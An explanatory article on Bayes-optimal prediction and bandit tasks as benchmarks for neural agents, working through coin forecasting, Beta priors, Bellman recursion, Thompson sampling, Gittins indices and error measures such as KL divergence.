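# Bayes-optimal bandit and prediction tasks as tests of how neural agents reason

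## What is a Bayes-optimal benchmark, and what can it tell us?

A Bayes-optimal benchmark is a small task of prediction or choice under uncertainty for which researchers can compute the best possible answer exactly. They train or prompt a neural network on the task and measure how close it comes to that answer. The name comes from Bayes' rule, the rule for updating the probability of each possible explanation as data arrive.

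The simplest case is a coin with an unknown tendency to land heads. A network receives three flips (heads, tails, heads) and must output the probability of heads on the fourth. Two thirds is one candidate, since two of the three flips were heads. Someone who thinks that nearly all coins are fair would stay near one half. The flips alone cannot settle the matter, because the right answer also depends on what sort of coin this was likely to be before anyone flipped it. So the experimenter fixes that too, and draws each coin's rate of heads at random, with every value between 0 and 1 equally likely. Now there is exactly one best answer, 0.6. Over many coins drawn in this way, a forecaster that gives 0.6 after this sequence will have a lower average log loss than a forecaster that gives any other number. (The log loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what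 then happened, so confident mistakes cost a lot.)

The prior is the set of probabilities given to the possible rates before any flips, and the posterior is the set given to them afterwards. The posterior predictive is the probability that the next flip lands heads, averaged over the possible rates with the posterior as weights; here it is 0.6. A yes/no outcome such as a flip is called a Bernoulli outcome. The usual priors for its rate are Beta distributions, which are curves over the range from 0 to 1 whose shape depends on two positive numbers. Beta(1,1) is flat, as assumed above. Beta(1,5) puts most of its weight on coins that seldom land heads. In the Beta-Bernoulli task, an agent predicts yes/no outcomes whose rate was drawn from a Beta prior.

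The order of the flips doesn't affect the best prediction, so an agent can remember only the counts of heads and tails and predict just as well. These two counts are a sufficient statistic. Ortega, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies*, drew the optimal coin predictor as a machine whose states are pairs of counts. Each flip moves the machine one step, and heads then tails leads to the same state as tails then heads.

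### Choosing as well as predicting

Coin prediction is passive because the network's predictions don't affect the flips. The two-armed bandit adds a choice. An agent faces two slot machines ("arms") with unknown payout rates, pulls one each turn, and sees only that arm's reward. The agent has a reason to exploit the arm that has paid better so far, but it learns about the other arm only by exploring, which may mean less reward now.

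Suppose one arm has paid out on six of ten pulls, the other is untried, and the prior for both is flat. With one pull left, the first arm is the better choice, because its expected payout is about 0.58, compared with 0.5 for the untried arm. With twenty pulls left, it is better to start with the untried arm, because an agent that finds it to be good can use it for the remaining nineteen. The Bayes-optimal agent exactly balances immediate reward against the value of learning, so it achieves the highest expected reward of any strategy when the arms come from the stated prior.

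"Optimal" therefore means optimal for a stated prior, objective and horizon. If the prior for the coin is Beta(1,5) instead of Beta(1,1), the best forecast after heads, tails, heads drops from 0.6 to one third. If the score depends only on whether the forecaster names the more likely side, forecasts of 0.51 and 0.99 are equally good. Thompson sampling, a popular bandit strategy, draws one set of payout rates from the posterior and pulls the arm that is best under that draw. Ortega and colleagues point out that it is optimal under log loss, as a prediction of what an expert who knew the rates would do, but does not in general earn the highest expected reward. They also describe the reward-maximising policy as tailored to its task distribution, so an agent that is optimal for one population of slot machines may do badly on another.

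### The case for tasks with known answers

If one network forecasts better than another, or better than a group of students, both may still be poor at it. Comparing each with a fixed optimum shows how far it falls short, and can also help locate the fault. Guiomar and Torre (2026), in *Reasoning under uncertainty in humans and language models*, measured people and a range of language models against one optimal policy, on a task that separates gathering evidence from drawing a conclusion from it. Extended reasoning improved the models' conclusions a great deal but their choice of evidence only modestly, a difference that ranking the models by total score would have hidden.

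Ordinary text offers no such zero point, because nobody knows what probability a perfect reasoner would give to the next word of a news article, and so nobody can measure how far a model falls short of it. Agarwal, Dalal and Misra (2025) make this argument in *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention*, and add that large models are too entangled with their training data for an observer to tell inference from recall. They propose a "Bayesian wind tunnel", a controlled prediction task with a known posterior and too many hypotheses to memorise. In one, the network must infer a secret one-to-one pairing of twenty symbols with twenty others. About 2.4 × 10^18 pairings exist and training covers 100,000 of them, so a network that predicts well on a new pairing cannot have memorised it. *Bayesian Wind Tunnels for Model Selection* (2026) likewise argues that measuring deviation from the right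 answer requires an exact formula for that answer, and applies this reasoning to a harder problem in which the network must also infer what kind of rule produced the data.

When a language model makes an odd bet, it may have reasoned badly, or it may have started from a different prior or pursued a different goal. In *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) rule out most differences in prior or goal by giving the model past cases that fix the posterior and a table of losses that fixes the goal. But their prompts still left the model to infer how the features of a case bear on its outcome. When they recomputed the "true" posterior under a different but reasonable rule, the measured errors of belief shrank, so some of what had looked like bad inference was a different reading of the problem. Researchers who experiment with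 prompted language models therefore need to scrutinize the prior as closely as the model.

An obvious limitation of these tasks is their tiny size, since exact optima can rarely be computed in richer settings. Sun and colleagues treat their benchmark as a litmus test, in which failure on a fully specified toy problem gives grounds for caution about messier ones. Success supports a much weaker conclusion about how a model will handle those problems. With reasoning switched on, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4.6 all made optimal decisions when each case had at most one yes/no feature. With five features, Gemini and Claude already lost some value, mostly because their probabilities were inaccurate.

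### How a network comes to face the task

Most of the small-network experiments rely on meta-training, which means training one network on many tasks from a distribution so that it can adapt to a new task without changing its weights (the adjustable numbers that training sets). For the coin task, the experimenter draws a hidden rate of heads from the prior, generates a sequence of flips, has the network forecast each flip from the earlier ones, adds up the log loss, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce it. The experimenter then resets the network's memory and repeats the process with a new coin. Ortega and colleagues trained one coin predictor on 1,000 batches of 100 sequences, each ten flips long. After training, the weights stay fixed, so the network can learn about a particular coin only through the way it processes that coin's flips.

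Most of the literature uses two kinds of network. A recurrent network takes in one item at a time and updates its memory, a list of numbers, at each step. A transformer, the design behind today's large language models, has the whole record in its input and computes each output from a weighted mix of the earlier positions. Adapting to examples in the input while the weights stay fixed is called in-context learning. The term covers both transformers that researchers meta-trained on coin flips and commercial language models that receive a list of flips in a prompt. The experimenter chose the training distribution for the meta-trained transformers but not for the commercial models.

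### Three claims about a successful agent

When a network does well on the coin or bandit task, someone who calls it Bayesian could be making any of three claims, each of which needs a different kind of evidence.

The weakest claim is about behaviour: the network's forecasts, or its winnings, come close to those of the optimal agent.

Another claim is that an agent is coherent, meaning that its forecasts after different histories fit together as a Bayesian's must, whatever its prior. Heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads have the same counts, so they must lead to the same forecast, a requirement called sufficient-statistic invariance. Forecasts must also fit together over time, which is called the martingale property. After heads, tails, heads, the optimal agent gives heads a probability of 0.6. Its next forecast will be two thirds if the next flip is heads and one half if it is tails,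 and the average of these, weighted by 0.6 and 0.4, is again 0.6. If an agent expected its forecast to rise on average, it should already have raised it. Falck, Wang and Holmes (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning in Large Language Models Bayesian?*, call the martingale property a fundamental requirement on any Bayesian learner when the order of the data carries no information.

The optimal agent tracks two counts for the coin and two counts per arm for the bandit. The strongest claim is that the network's internal states track the same quantities, so that one could translate its states into the optimal agent's and back as the data come in.

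Coherence is neither necessary nor sufficient for good performance. A forecaster that always says one half forecasts badly but is perfectly coherent, since a Bayesian who was certain that every coin is fair would give the same answers. *Is In-Context Reinforcement Learning A Posterior Sampler?* (Chen, Du and colleagues, 2026) reports the reverse case in experiments with the Decision-Pretrained Transformer, which is trained to predict the optimal action from a record of past actions and rewards. Earlier theory held that, with unlimited data and a flexible enough network, it would choose arms exactly as a sampler from the posterior does. In practice, its choices and those of two variants could track Thompson sampling closely even though all three networks failed the invariance test. The two variants also predict rewards, which allows the martingale test, and they failed that as well. Reward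 can miss such failures because an agent can shift its probabilities between two nearly equal arms for no good reason and lose almost nothing. The paper's tests look for systematic differences in the action probabilities and can detect small ones, so the result counts more strongly against an exact posterior sampler than against a rough approximation to one.

The step from behaviour to internal states is harder still, because many different beliefs lead to the same act. In *Bayesian Fine-tuning Yields Language Models that are as Bayesian as their Beliefs Allow*, Tsvilodub, Waldis and colleagues (2026) break a decision into a belief about the hidden facts, a set of preferences over actions that follows from the belief, and the action itself, and note that information is lost at each step. For example, everyone who thinks heads is more likely than tails will bet on heads. Aswadi, Ma and Wei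 (2026) stress in *What does a Bayes-filtered transformer believe?* that even an exact probability reveals little about the belief behind it. An agent that is certain a coin lands heads 60% of the time and an agent that is unsure of the rate, but expects 60% on average, both give heads a probability of 0.6. Their predictions differ only after they see the next flip, when the uncertain agent changes its estimate.

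Testing more histories narrows this gap. In principle, coherent forecasts for every possible sequence of every length would determine the prior completely. But experiments sample a limited set of short sequences, and even a complete match would not show how the network computes its forecasts. Twenty flips can produce about a million different sequences but only 21 possible totals of heads. A network could keep the counts, or it could give each sequence its own internal state and attach the right forecast to each one. *Meta-trained agents implement Bayes-optimal agents* (Mikulik, Delétang and colleagues, 2020) raises this possibility for recurrent networks, whose memory may be in different states after heads-tails-heads and tails-heads-heads even though the optimal agent does not distinguish them. Training rewards good forecasts but not economical memory. *Predictive Coding Enhances Meta-RL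 To Achieve Interpretable Bayes-Optimal Belief Representation Under Partial Observability* (Kuo, Dabney and colleagues, 2025) likewise reports that recurrent agents come close to the optimal return on the two-armed bandit, but their internal states deviate from the optimal agent's.

### Why the inside matters

Mikulik and colleagues compared recurrent networks with optimal agents in both behaviour and internal structure. They give two reasons to care how a network makes its forecasts, even if it forecasts well.

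One reason to study how meta-trained systems represent a task is generalisation. Meta-training may produce systems that cope with unfamiliar situations, and some researchers argue that understanding their representations can guide the choice of network and training tasks. For example, two networks can make identical forecasts on the coin sequences used in training, which are up to twenty flips long. If one of them counts heads and tails, it can apply the same procedure to longer sequences, at least until its memory runs out of precision, while a network that has memorised forecasts for particular sequences has no procedure for the twenty-first flip. Kuo and colleagues similarly think that wasteful representations limit an agent's ability to adapt, and they report that agents with better representations generalised better.

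The other reason is safety. Mikulik and colleagues argue that people need to understand how advanced systems work to deploy them safely and operate them reliably, though they concede that the same understanding may help people build more capable systems. They also hope to sort agents into classes whose members compute in equivalent ways, so that a finding about one member would hold for the rest. But their method establishes equivalence only approximately, and only on the input sequences they sampled. Two agents in the same class could still differ on other inputs, and unusual inputs are often the ones that matter for safety.

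Ortega and colleagues argue that a network can also end up meta-training itself without its designers intending it. They say this can happen when a network of limited capacity learns continually from a single stream of data, because the stream naturally breaks up into episodes that act like separate tasks. The designers then haven't chosen the prior and cannot easily control what strategy the network acquires.

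## How is the optimal answer worked out?

The best forecast for the coin is the ratio of two integrals. A coin whose rate of heads is θ produces heads, tails, heads with probability θ²(1 − θ). Under the flat prior Beta(1,1), the probability of that sequence is the average of θ²(1 − θ) over θ from 0 to 1, which is 1/3 − 1/4 = 1/12. The probability of heads, tails, heads, heads is likewise the average of θ³(1 − θ), which is 1/4 − 1/5 = 1/20. The chance that the fourth flip lands heads, given the first three, is therefore 1/20 divided by 1/12, or 3/5, which matches the 0.6 in the earlier example.

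### The rule for any Beta prior

A Beta(a, b) prior gives each rate θ a weight proportional to θ^(a−1) × (1 − θ)^(b−1). Bayes' rule multiplies this weight by the probability of the data at that rate, which for h heads and t tails is θ^h × (1 − θ)^t. Adding the exponents gives a new weight proportional to θ^(a+h−1) × (1 − θ)^(b+t−1). This is a Beta(a + h, b + t) distribution, so each head adds 1 to a and each tail adds 1 to b.

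The average of θ under Beta(a, b) is a/(a + b). Applied to the posterior, this gives the posterior predictive:

probability that the next flip is heads = (a + h) / (a + b + h + t)

Jacko (2019), in *The Finite-Horizon Two-Armed Bandit Problem with Binary Responses*, interprets a and b as counts of imaginary observations made before the experiment. On this reading, a Beta(1,5) prior is equivalent to having already seen one head and five tails. The answers below are for the sequence heads, tails, heads under each of the three priors that Mikulik and colleagues used in their coin tasks.

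| Prior | Probability of heads next | Probability of the whole sequence | Total log loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Beta(1,1) | 3/5 | 1/12 | 3.58 bits |
| Beta(1/2,1/2) | 5/8 | 1/16 | 4 bits |
| Beta(1,5) | 1/3 | 5/168 | 5.07 bits |

With the flat prior, the formula becomes (h + 1)/(h + t + 2), Laplace's rule of succession. With Beta(1/2,1/2) it becomes (h + 1/2)/(h + t + 1), the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator, which is common in data compression. Beta(1/2,1/2) puts extra weight on coins that nearly always land the same way, so its forecasts move further on early evidence. After a single head, the Krichevsky-Trofimov estimator gives a probability of 3/4 for another head, while Laplace's rule gives 2/3.

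Multiplying the forecasts for each flip also gives the sequence probabilities in the table. Laplace's rule assigns 1/2 to the first head, 1/3 to the tail and 1/2 to the second head, for a product of 1/12. The Krichevsky-Trofimov forecasts are 1/2, 1/4 and 1/2, for a product of 1/16. Taking negative logarithms to base 2 turns each product into a sum of losses in bits, which is 1 + 1.58 + 1 = 3.58 for Laplace and 1 + 2 + 1 = 4 for Krichevsky-Trofimov.

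A forecaster who always said one half would have had a loss of only 3 bits on this sequence, less than any of the three Bayesians. Laplace's rule is still optimal for the flat prior, because optimality here means the lowest average loss over coins drawn from that prior. On three heads in a row, the constant forecaster's loss is again 3 bits, while Laplace's rule loses 2 and Krichevsky-Trofimov 1.68. Averaged over all eight possible sequences, with rates drawn from the flat prior, the losses are 2.79 bits for Laplace, 2.84 for Krichevsky-Trofimov and 3 for the constant forecaster. Using the Krichevsky-Trofimov prior when the similar flat prior is correct therefore adds about 0.05 bits of loss over three flips, so an experimenter who looked only at average loss would need many coins to tell the two forecasters apart.

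The posterior predictive is the best forecast under log loss. Suppose the posterior predictive probability of heads, given everything the forecaster has seen, is p, and the forecaster assigns heads probability q. The expected loss is −p log q − (1 − p) log(1 − q). Its slope with respect to q is zero only at q = p, and the loss rises on either side. Ortega and colleagues give the version for whole sequences, in which the expected loss is lowest when the forecaster assigns each sequence its average probability across the hidden facts, weighted by the prior.

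Not knowing the hidden fact adds only a limited amount to the Bayesian's total log loss. Suppose there are ten possible coins, all equally likely beforehand. The Bayesian's probability for any sequence is the average of the probabilities under the ten coins, so it is at least a tenth of the probability under the true coin. The Bayesian's total log loss therefore exceeds that of someone who knew the coin by at most log₂ 10, about 3.3 bits, however long the sequence. As the number of flips grows, the average excess per flip approaches zero.

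The choice of Beta prior also matters less as the number of flips grows. After 60 heads in 100 flips, the three priors in the table give probabilities of heads of 0.598, 0.599 and 0.575, so it is hard to tell from long sequences which prior a network has learned.

### Planning backwards from the last pull

Unlike a coin forecaster, who can optimise each forecast separately, a bandit player has to plan pulls together, because the value of what a pull reveals depends on what the player does later. In 1956 Richard Bellman proposed working backwards from the end, using a method he had named dynamic programming.

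If both arms have Beta priors, write a1 and b1 for the successes and failures on arm 1, and a2 and b2 for those on arm 2, with the prior's imaginary observations included. Arm 1's expected payout is then m1 = a1/(a1 + b1). Let V(n; a1, b1, a2, b2) be the highest expected total reward with n pulls left. With no pulls left, V is zero. With n left, the value of pulling arm 1 is

Q1 = m1 × [1 + V(n−1; a1+1, b1, a2, b2)] + (1 − m1) × V(n−1; a1, b1+1, a2, b2)

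The bracketed part covers a success, which gives a reward of 1 and adds 1 to a1, and the rest covers a failure, which gives no reward and adds 1 to b1. Q2 is the same expression for arm 2, with arm 2's counts changing instead, and V(n; a1, b1, a2, b2) is the larger of Q1 and Q2. This is the Bellman equation. A computer solves it for every set of counts with one pull left, uses those values to solve it for two pulls left, and so on back to the start. If later rewards count for less, each V on the right is multiplied by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1.

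This calculation does not use the unknown payout rates. Given the counts, the posterior predictive is the exact probability of a success, so the agent faces a decision problem with known odds, in which each state is a set of counts. The equation has no separate bonus for exploring. Information has value only because the agent may choose differently after a success than after a failure. An optimal agent never needs to randomise, since, as Jacko notes, mixing two actions can be optimal only if both are optimal on their own.

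### A game of two pulls

The smallest interesting case has one arm with a known payout rate of 0.55, one arm with a flat prior, and two pulls.

On the last pull, the agent has no later pulls in which to use what it learns, so it should take the arm with the higher expected payout. If it has not tried the unknown arm, that arm's expected payout is 0.5 and the known arm is better. If the unknown arm has succeeded once, its posterior is Beta(2,1) and its expected payout is 2/3, so the agent should pull it again. If it has failed once, its posterior is Beta(1,2) and its expected payout is 1/3, so the agent should go back to the known arm.

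An agent that uses its first pull on the known arm learns nothing and pulls it again, for a total of 0.55 + 0.55 = 1.100. An agent that starts with the unknown arm expects 0.5 from the first pull. Its second pull is then worth 2/3 half the time and 0.55 the other half, so its expected total is 0.5 + 0.333 + 0.275 = 1.108.

The agent should try the unknown arm first, even though that arm looks worse. Doing so lowers the expected first reward by 0.05 but raises the expected second reward from 0.55 to 0.608. All of the gain comes from being able to use the first result to choose the second pull. An agent that had to pull the unknown arm twice would expect a total reward of only 1.0.

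A slightly better known arm would reverse the choice. If the known arm's success rate is k, trying the unknown arm first gives an expected total reward of 0.5 + 1/3 + k/2 over the two pulls, and staying with the known arm gives 2k. These are equal at k = 5/9, about 0.556. In longer games, the unknown arm is worth trying even against a much better known arm. *Multi-armed Bandit Models for the Optimal Design of Clinical Trials* (Villar, Bowden and Wason, 2015) lists the break-even rate for an untried arm with a flat prior as about 0.81 with 40 pulls left and 0.86 with 80.

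Even the optimal agent has a regret of about 0.19, because a player who knew both arms' rates would take the better arm twice and expect to earn 1.303.

### Thompson sampling in the same game

Thompson sampling needs no planning. The agent draws a random payout rate for each arm from the posterior and pulls the arm with the higher draw. It therefore chooses each arm with a probability equal to the posterior probability that the arm is the best one. Jacko traces the two-armed problem to the 1933 paper in which William Thompson proposed the method.

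In the two-pull game, the draw for the known arm is always 0.55. The draw for the untried arm is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, so it exceeds 0.55 with probability 0.45.

The agent starts with the known arm with probability 0.55. It learns nothing from that pull, so it chooses between the arms with the same probabilities on the last pull, which is worth 0.45 × 0.5 + 0.55 × 0.55 = 0.5275. Adding the 0.55 expected from the first pull gives a total of 1.0775 on this branch.

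With probability 0.45, Thompson sampling pulls the unknown arm first, for an expected reward of 0.5. After a success, a draw from Beta(2,1) exceeds 0.55 with probability 1 − 0.55² = 0.6975, so the expected reward from the last pull is 0.6975 × 2/3 + 0.3025 × 0.55 = 0.631. After a failure, a draw from Beta(1,2) exceeds 0.55 with probability 0.45² = 0.2025, so the expected reward from the last pull is 0.2025 × 1/3 + 0.7975 × 0.55 = 0.506. Success and failure are equally likely, so the last pull adds 0.569 on average, and the expected total on this branch is 0.5 + 0.569 = 1.069.

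Weighting the branches by 0.55 and 0.45 gives Thompson sampling an expected reward of 1.074. This is below both the optimal 1.108 and the 1.100 of an agent that never explores, so Thompson sampling is not Bayes-optimal. Most of its loss comes from the last pull. An agent that used Thompson sampling for the first pull and then chose the arm with the higher expected reward would earn 1.104. Thompson sampling ignores how many pulls remain, so it still explores on the last pull, when no later choice can benefit.

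This flaw is worst in a two-pull game, where half of all pulls are last pulls, but it can persist in much longer games. Villar and colleagues simulated a clinical trial with 148 patients and two treatments that worked for 30% and 50% of them. Giving everyone the better treatment would have produced 74 successes on average. A form of Thompson sampling that randomised less as the trial went on produced 64.9, and equal randomisation produced 59.2. Two rules that account for the value of learning, described in the next pages, each produced more than 70. These figures are for one pair of true success rates, not an average over a prior, so they illustrate the gap but don't measure it in the Bayesian sense.

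Thompson sampling is nonetheless popular because it takes little computation, just one random draw per arm per turn. A network can also learn it by imitating experts who know the payout rates.

### How the cost grows

Solving the Bellman equation separately for every history is impractical even for short games. Each pull has two possible arms and two possible results, so a 20-pull game has 4^20, or about a trillion, possible histories. But histories with the same four counts, one for each result on each arm, lead to the same state, and the computer has to solve each state only once. There are 10,626 ways to spread at most 20 pulls over the four counts.

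With K arms and n pulls, there are 2K counts, and the number of combinations is the binomial coefficient "n + 2K choose 2K". Its values for a few sizes are below.

| Arms | 20 pulls | 100 pulls |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 10,626 | 4.6 million |
| 3 | 230,230 | 1.7 billion |
| 5 | 30 million | 4.7 × 10^13 |

For long games, doubling the horizon multiplies the computation by about 16 with two arms and by about 64 with three. Adding arms increases the computation more than lengthening the game does, because the computation grows as a power of the horizon and each extra arm raises the exponent.

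Computers can solve two-armed bandits exactly, even for games of more than a thousand pulls. Jacko counts among the field's myths the idea that exact solutions are out of reach beyond small horizons. His software found the best action for every set of counts in a 60-pull game in about 4 milliseconds, and in a 240-pull game in under a second. On a machine with about 32 gigabytes of memory, it handled 1,440 pulls, or 4,440 when computing only the best first move. Code his colleagues and students had written for the same task was roughly a hundred times slower, which may partly explain why the problem is thought to be hard.

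### The Gittins index

With many arms, the four-number board grows to dozens of dimensions, and working backwards becomes impractical. The problem had been notorious for decades when John Gittins and his colleague Jones found a way around this in 1974. They gave each arm a score that depends on that arm alone, and proved that under certain conditions an agent does best by always pulling the arm with the highest score. Gittins set out the theory in a 1979 paper.

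The score measures how good a known arm would have to be before the agent preferred it to this one, the same question that came up in the two-pull game. The calculation assumes an agent that has only this arm and may stop at any time after the first pull. Each possible stopping rule has a ratio, which is the expected discounted reward up to the stop divided by the expected discounted number of pulls. The highest of these ratios is the Gittins index, which *The Gittins Index for a Transparent One-Armed Bandit* (2026) describes as the maximal discounted average reward attainable by an optimal choice of when to stop.

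The two-pull game has a short-horizon version of this. The best stopping rule for the unknown arm is to pull once and pull again only after a success. This rule earns an average of 0.5 + 1/2 × 2/3 = 0.833 over an average of 1.5 pulls. Dividing the first average by the second gives 5/9, the break-even rate found above.

An arm's index exceeds its expected payout by an amount that reflects the value of learning about the arm. Villar and colleagues tabulate the index for a discount factor of 0.99. An untried arm with a flat prior has an expected payout of 0.5 and an index of 0.870. After one success and two failures, an arm has an expected payout of 0.4 and an index of 0.673. After five successes and five failures, the expected payout is 0.5, but the index is lower, at 0.650. Given a choice between these last two arms, the agent should pull the one with the lower expected payout, because it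 has been pulled only three times rather than ten and its true payout rate is much less certain.

The lecture notes *Algorithms and Uncertainty* point out that the calculation for one arm depends only on that arm's state. One table, with an entry for each pair of success and failure counts, therefore works for every arm with a Beta prior, however many there are. In a 100-pull game, this table has 5,151 entries, whereas a table covering every combined state of five arms has tens of trillions.

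### Why separate scores are enough

Arms can be scored separately, even though the value of exploring one would seem to depend on how good the others are. Richard Weber gave a proof of this in 1992 that needs almost no algebra, and *bandit theory part i* (2016) reproduces it.

Suppose a casino charges for each pull and sets a separate charge for each arm. An arm's Gittins index is its fair charge, the highest price per pull at which a player who could stop at any time would still be willing to play it. The casino starts by posting each arm's fair charge. If poor results bring an arm's fair charge below the posted one, the casino lowers the posted charge to match. It never raises a posted charge, so if good results raise an arm's fair charge, the player pays less than that charge to keep playing it.

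No strategy makes an expected profit against these charges, so the expected discounted reward of any strategy is at most the expected discounted total of the charges paid. A player can break even, but only by never leaving an arm while its index is above its charge. The player who always pulls the arm with the highest index meets this condition, because an arm whose index rises after a pull still has the highest index.

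The index player pays at least as much as any other player, after discounting. An arm's posted charge can never rise, and it depends only on that arm's own successes and failures, so a strategy just determines how the arms' sequences of charges are interleaved. Early payments count for more than late ones, so the discounted total is largest when the highest charges come first, which is the order in which the index player pays them. On average, the index player gets back everything they pay and no other player gets back more than they pay, so no strategy can earn more than the index player's.

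### Where the theorem stops

The proof requires that the agent pull one arm at a time, that an arm not change while it is left alone, and that the arms be independent under the prior. *Some results on the Gittins index for a normal reward process* states the independence condition explicitly. In an early version of the two-armed bandit, the arms are not independent. The player knows the two payout rates but not which arm has which, so a success on one arm is also evidence about the other.

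The remaining conditions are that the game has no fixed end and that discounting is geometric, so that a reward k pulls from now counts γ^k as much as one now. If a player then leaves an arm for five pulls, the arm's future rewards and charges all shrink by the same factor, γ^5, and its fair charge does not change. In a game with a fixed last pull, spending five pulls elsewhere leaves less time to profit from anything learned about the arm, so its fair charge drops even though nobody has pulled it. Villar and colleagues show that, with an index that accounts for the number of pulls left, the arm with one success and two failures still beats the arm with five of each when 80 pulls remain, but narrowly loses to it when 40 remain.

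Adapting the index to the horizon helps, but it does not guarantee an optimal choice. *Regret Analysis of the Finite-Horizon Gittins Index Strategy for Multi-Armed Bandits* (Lattimore, 2015) gives a counterexample with only two pulls and normally distributed rewards. Arm 1 has an expected reward of 0 and is more uncertain than arm 2. Arm 2 has the higher finite-horizon index once its expected reward exceeds about 0.082, but by the Bellman equation it is the better choice only above about 0.116. Between these values, following the index leads to the wrong arm. Lattimore notes that an index rule is exactly optimal even with a fixed end when one of two arms has a known payout, as in the two-pull game described earlier.

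Mikulik and colleagues use Gittins indices to define the optimal agent in their bandit tasks. They write down the Bellman recursion, note that evaluating it naively is intractable, and use precomputed indices instead. But the theorem that Gittins indices are optimal assumes an endless game, and their episodes end after 20 pulls. With their discount factor of 0.95, about 36% of an endless game's total weight would come after pull 20. The theorem therefore does not apply, and the agent they call Bayes-optimal is not guaranteed to be so.

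An index for the endless game could lead an agent to choose the wrong arm near the end of an episode. One rule is to pull an untried arm, with a flat prior, until its first failure. With a discount of 0.95, this rule yields 2.27 discounted successes over 3.15 discounted pulls, or 0.72 per pull, so the arm's index is at least 0.72. On the last pull of an episode, an agent following this index would choose the untried arm, which succeeds half the time, over an arm known to succeed 70% of the time. A finite-horizon index avoids that mistake, but Lattimore's counterexample shows that it can lead to others.

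Using a stand-in for the exact optimum probably makes little practical difference. Lattimore found that the finite-horizon index and exact Bayesian play behaved almost identically on two arms with normally distributed rewards over 2,000 pulls. In the simulated trial of Villar and colleagues, the endless-game index produced 70.2 successes and the finite-horizon index 70.7. Neither test used Mikulik and colleagues' task, but both suggest that their stand-in earns close to the maximum possible reward. A trained network that matches the stand-in would then also be close to optimal, although a network could in principle earn slightly more.

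An experimenter can avoid the doubt for bandits with yes/no rewards, because a present-day computer can solve 10,626 combinations of counts in a fraction of a second. The normal-reward bandits in the same study are harder because their rewards can take any value, so the recursion needs an approximation. According to Jacko, a researcher named Steck programmed the backward recursion on a Univac 1105 in 1964 and published the optimal choices for a game cut off at 25 pulls with a discount factor of 0.95.

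## How is an agent's distance from the optimum measured?

The usual measure for predictions is excess log loss, which is the agent's average log loss minus the optimal forecaster's. Suppose the best forecast is 0.6, as it was after heads, tails, heads, and a network outputs 0.7. Across many coins that produce this sequence, 60% of the next flips land heads, so the network's average loss is −0.6 log₂ 0.7 − 0.4 log₂ 0.3 = 1.004 bits. The optimal forecaster still loses 0.971 bits on average, because nobody can know how the flip will land. The network's excess log loss is therefore about 0.033 bits.

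An experimenter can get the same number from the two forecasts alone, without flipping any coins. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the optimum p to the agent's forecast q is

p log₂(p/q) + (1 − p) log₂((1 − p)/(1 − q))

If a coin lands heads with probability 0.6 and the network forecasts 0.7, its expected log loss exceeds the optimal forecaster's by 0.6 log₂(0.6/0.7) + 0.4 log₂(0.4/0.3) = −0.133 + 0.166 = 0.033 bits. Calculating the gap from the forecasts avoids much of the noise in comparing losses on individual flips, since the network has a lower loss than the optimal forecaster on the 60% of flips that land heads.

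Mikulik and colleagues used this divergence for their prediction tasks. They gave the network and the optimal predictor the same 500 sequences of 20 observations, added up the divergences across the steps of each sequence, and averaged the totals.

Two other measures are common. Total variation distance is the largest difference between the probabilities two forecasts give to any event. For a coin with forecasts p and q of heads, it is |p − q|. Entropy error compares how uncertain the two forecasts are. The entropy of a forecast is the log loss it would incur on average if it were correct, so it is 1 bit for a forecast of 0.5 and 0 for a forecast of 0 or 1. The table shows how each measure scores four agents when the optimum is 0.6.

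| Agent's forecast | KL, optimum to agent (bits) | KL, agent to optimum (bits) | Total variation | Entropy error (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.7 | 0.033 | 0.031 | 0.1 | 0.090 |
| 0.5 | 0.029 | 0.029 | 0.1 | 0.029 |
| 0.4 | 0.117 | 0.117 | 0.2 | 0 |
| 1.0 | infinite | 0.737 | 0.4 | 0.971 |

KL divergence depends on the direction. From optimum to agent, it is infinite if the agent rules out something that can happen. From agent to optimum, that mistake gives a finite divergence, but giving any probability to something the optimum rules out makes it infinite. KL also shrinks roughly with the square of the error, so small errors almost vanish. If the optimum is 0.6, a forecast of 0.7 has a divergence of 0.033 bits from optimum to agent, and a forecast of 0.65 has only 0.008. Total variation is easier to read but ignores where on the scale the error falls. It is 0.1 for the forecast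 of 0.7 and also for a forecast of 0.99 when the optimum is 0.89, though the KL divergence of the second is 0.244 bits.

Entropy error has the most serious weakness. If the optimal prediction is 0.6, an agent that predicts 0.4 favors the wrong side of the coin, yet its entropy error is zero because the two predictions are equally uncertain. Agarwal and colleagues nonetheless use entropy error as their main measure. In their task of inferring a secret pairing of symbols, four possible answers might remain, each with probability 1/4, for an entropy of 2 bits. A network that spread its probability evenly over four symbols already ruled out would have the same entropy. They acknowledge that equal entropies do not generally imply equal distributions, but argue that the structure of their tasks makes such coincidences unlikely, and they report KL divergence and total variation as a check.

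That check supports their claim, but the exact figures look unreliable. They report the KL divergence from model to optimum, which should be infinite in the pairing task because the optimum gives used symbols zero probability and a network almost never does. They may have truncated the calculation or used the other direction. The reported KL divergence and total variation also conflict in their other main task, where an unseen state changes at random and affects which symbol appears. The average divergence there is 1.1 × 10⁻⁴ nats (1 nat is 1.44 bits). By Pinsker's inequality, total variation cannot exceed the square root of half the divergence in nats, which is 0.0074 here, but the reported value is 0.018. Either value would still be a small error.

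Any average over test sequences can also hide large errors on rare ones. With a Beta(1,5) prior, a run of 20 heads occurs about once in 53,000 sequences. A test on 500 sequences would almost certainly not include one, so the average would not reflect the network's error on it.

### Comparing choices in a bandit

In a bandit, two agents can choose differently and both be optimal. If both arms have the same prior, an agent that always starts with arm 1 and an agent that always starts with arm 2 have the same expected reward. But the total variation distance between their first choices is 1, the maximum, and the KL divergence is infinite.

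Mikulik and colleagues measure distance from the optimum as the absolute difference between the network's average total reward and the optimal agent's, so a network isn't penalized for choosing differently between equally good actions. However, chance differences in reward increase this measure whichever agent they favor, so even a perfect network would usually score above zero. Another drawback is that the published formula doesn't discount rewards, although the networks were trained on discounted rewards, and an agent that is optimal for one total may not be optimal for the other.

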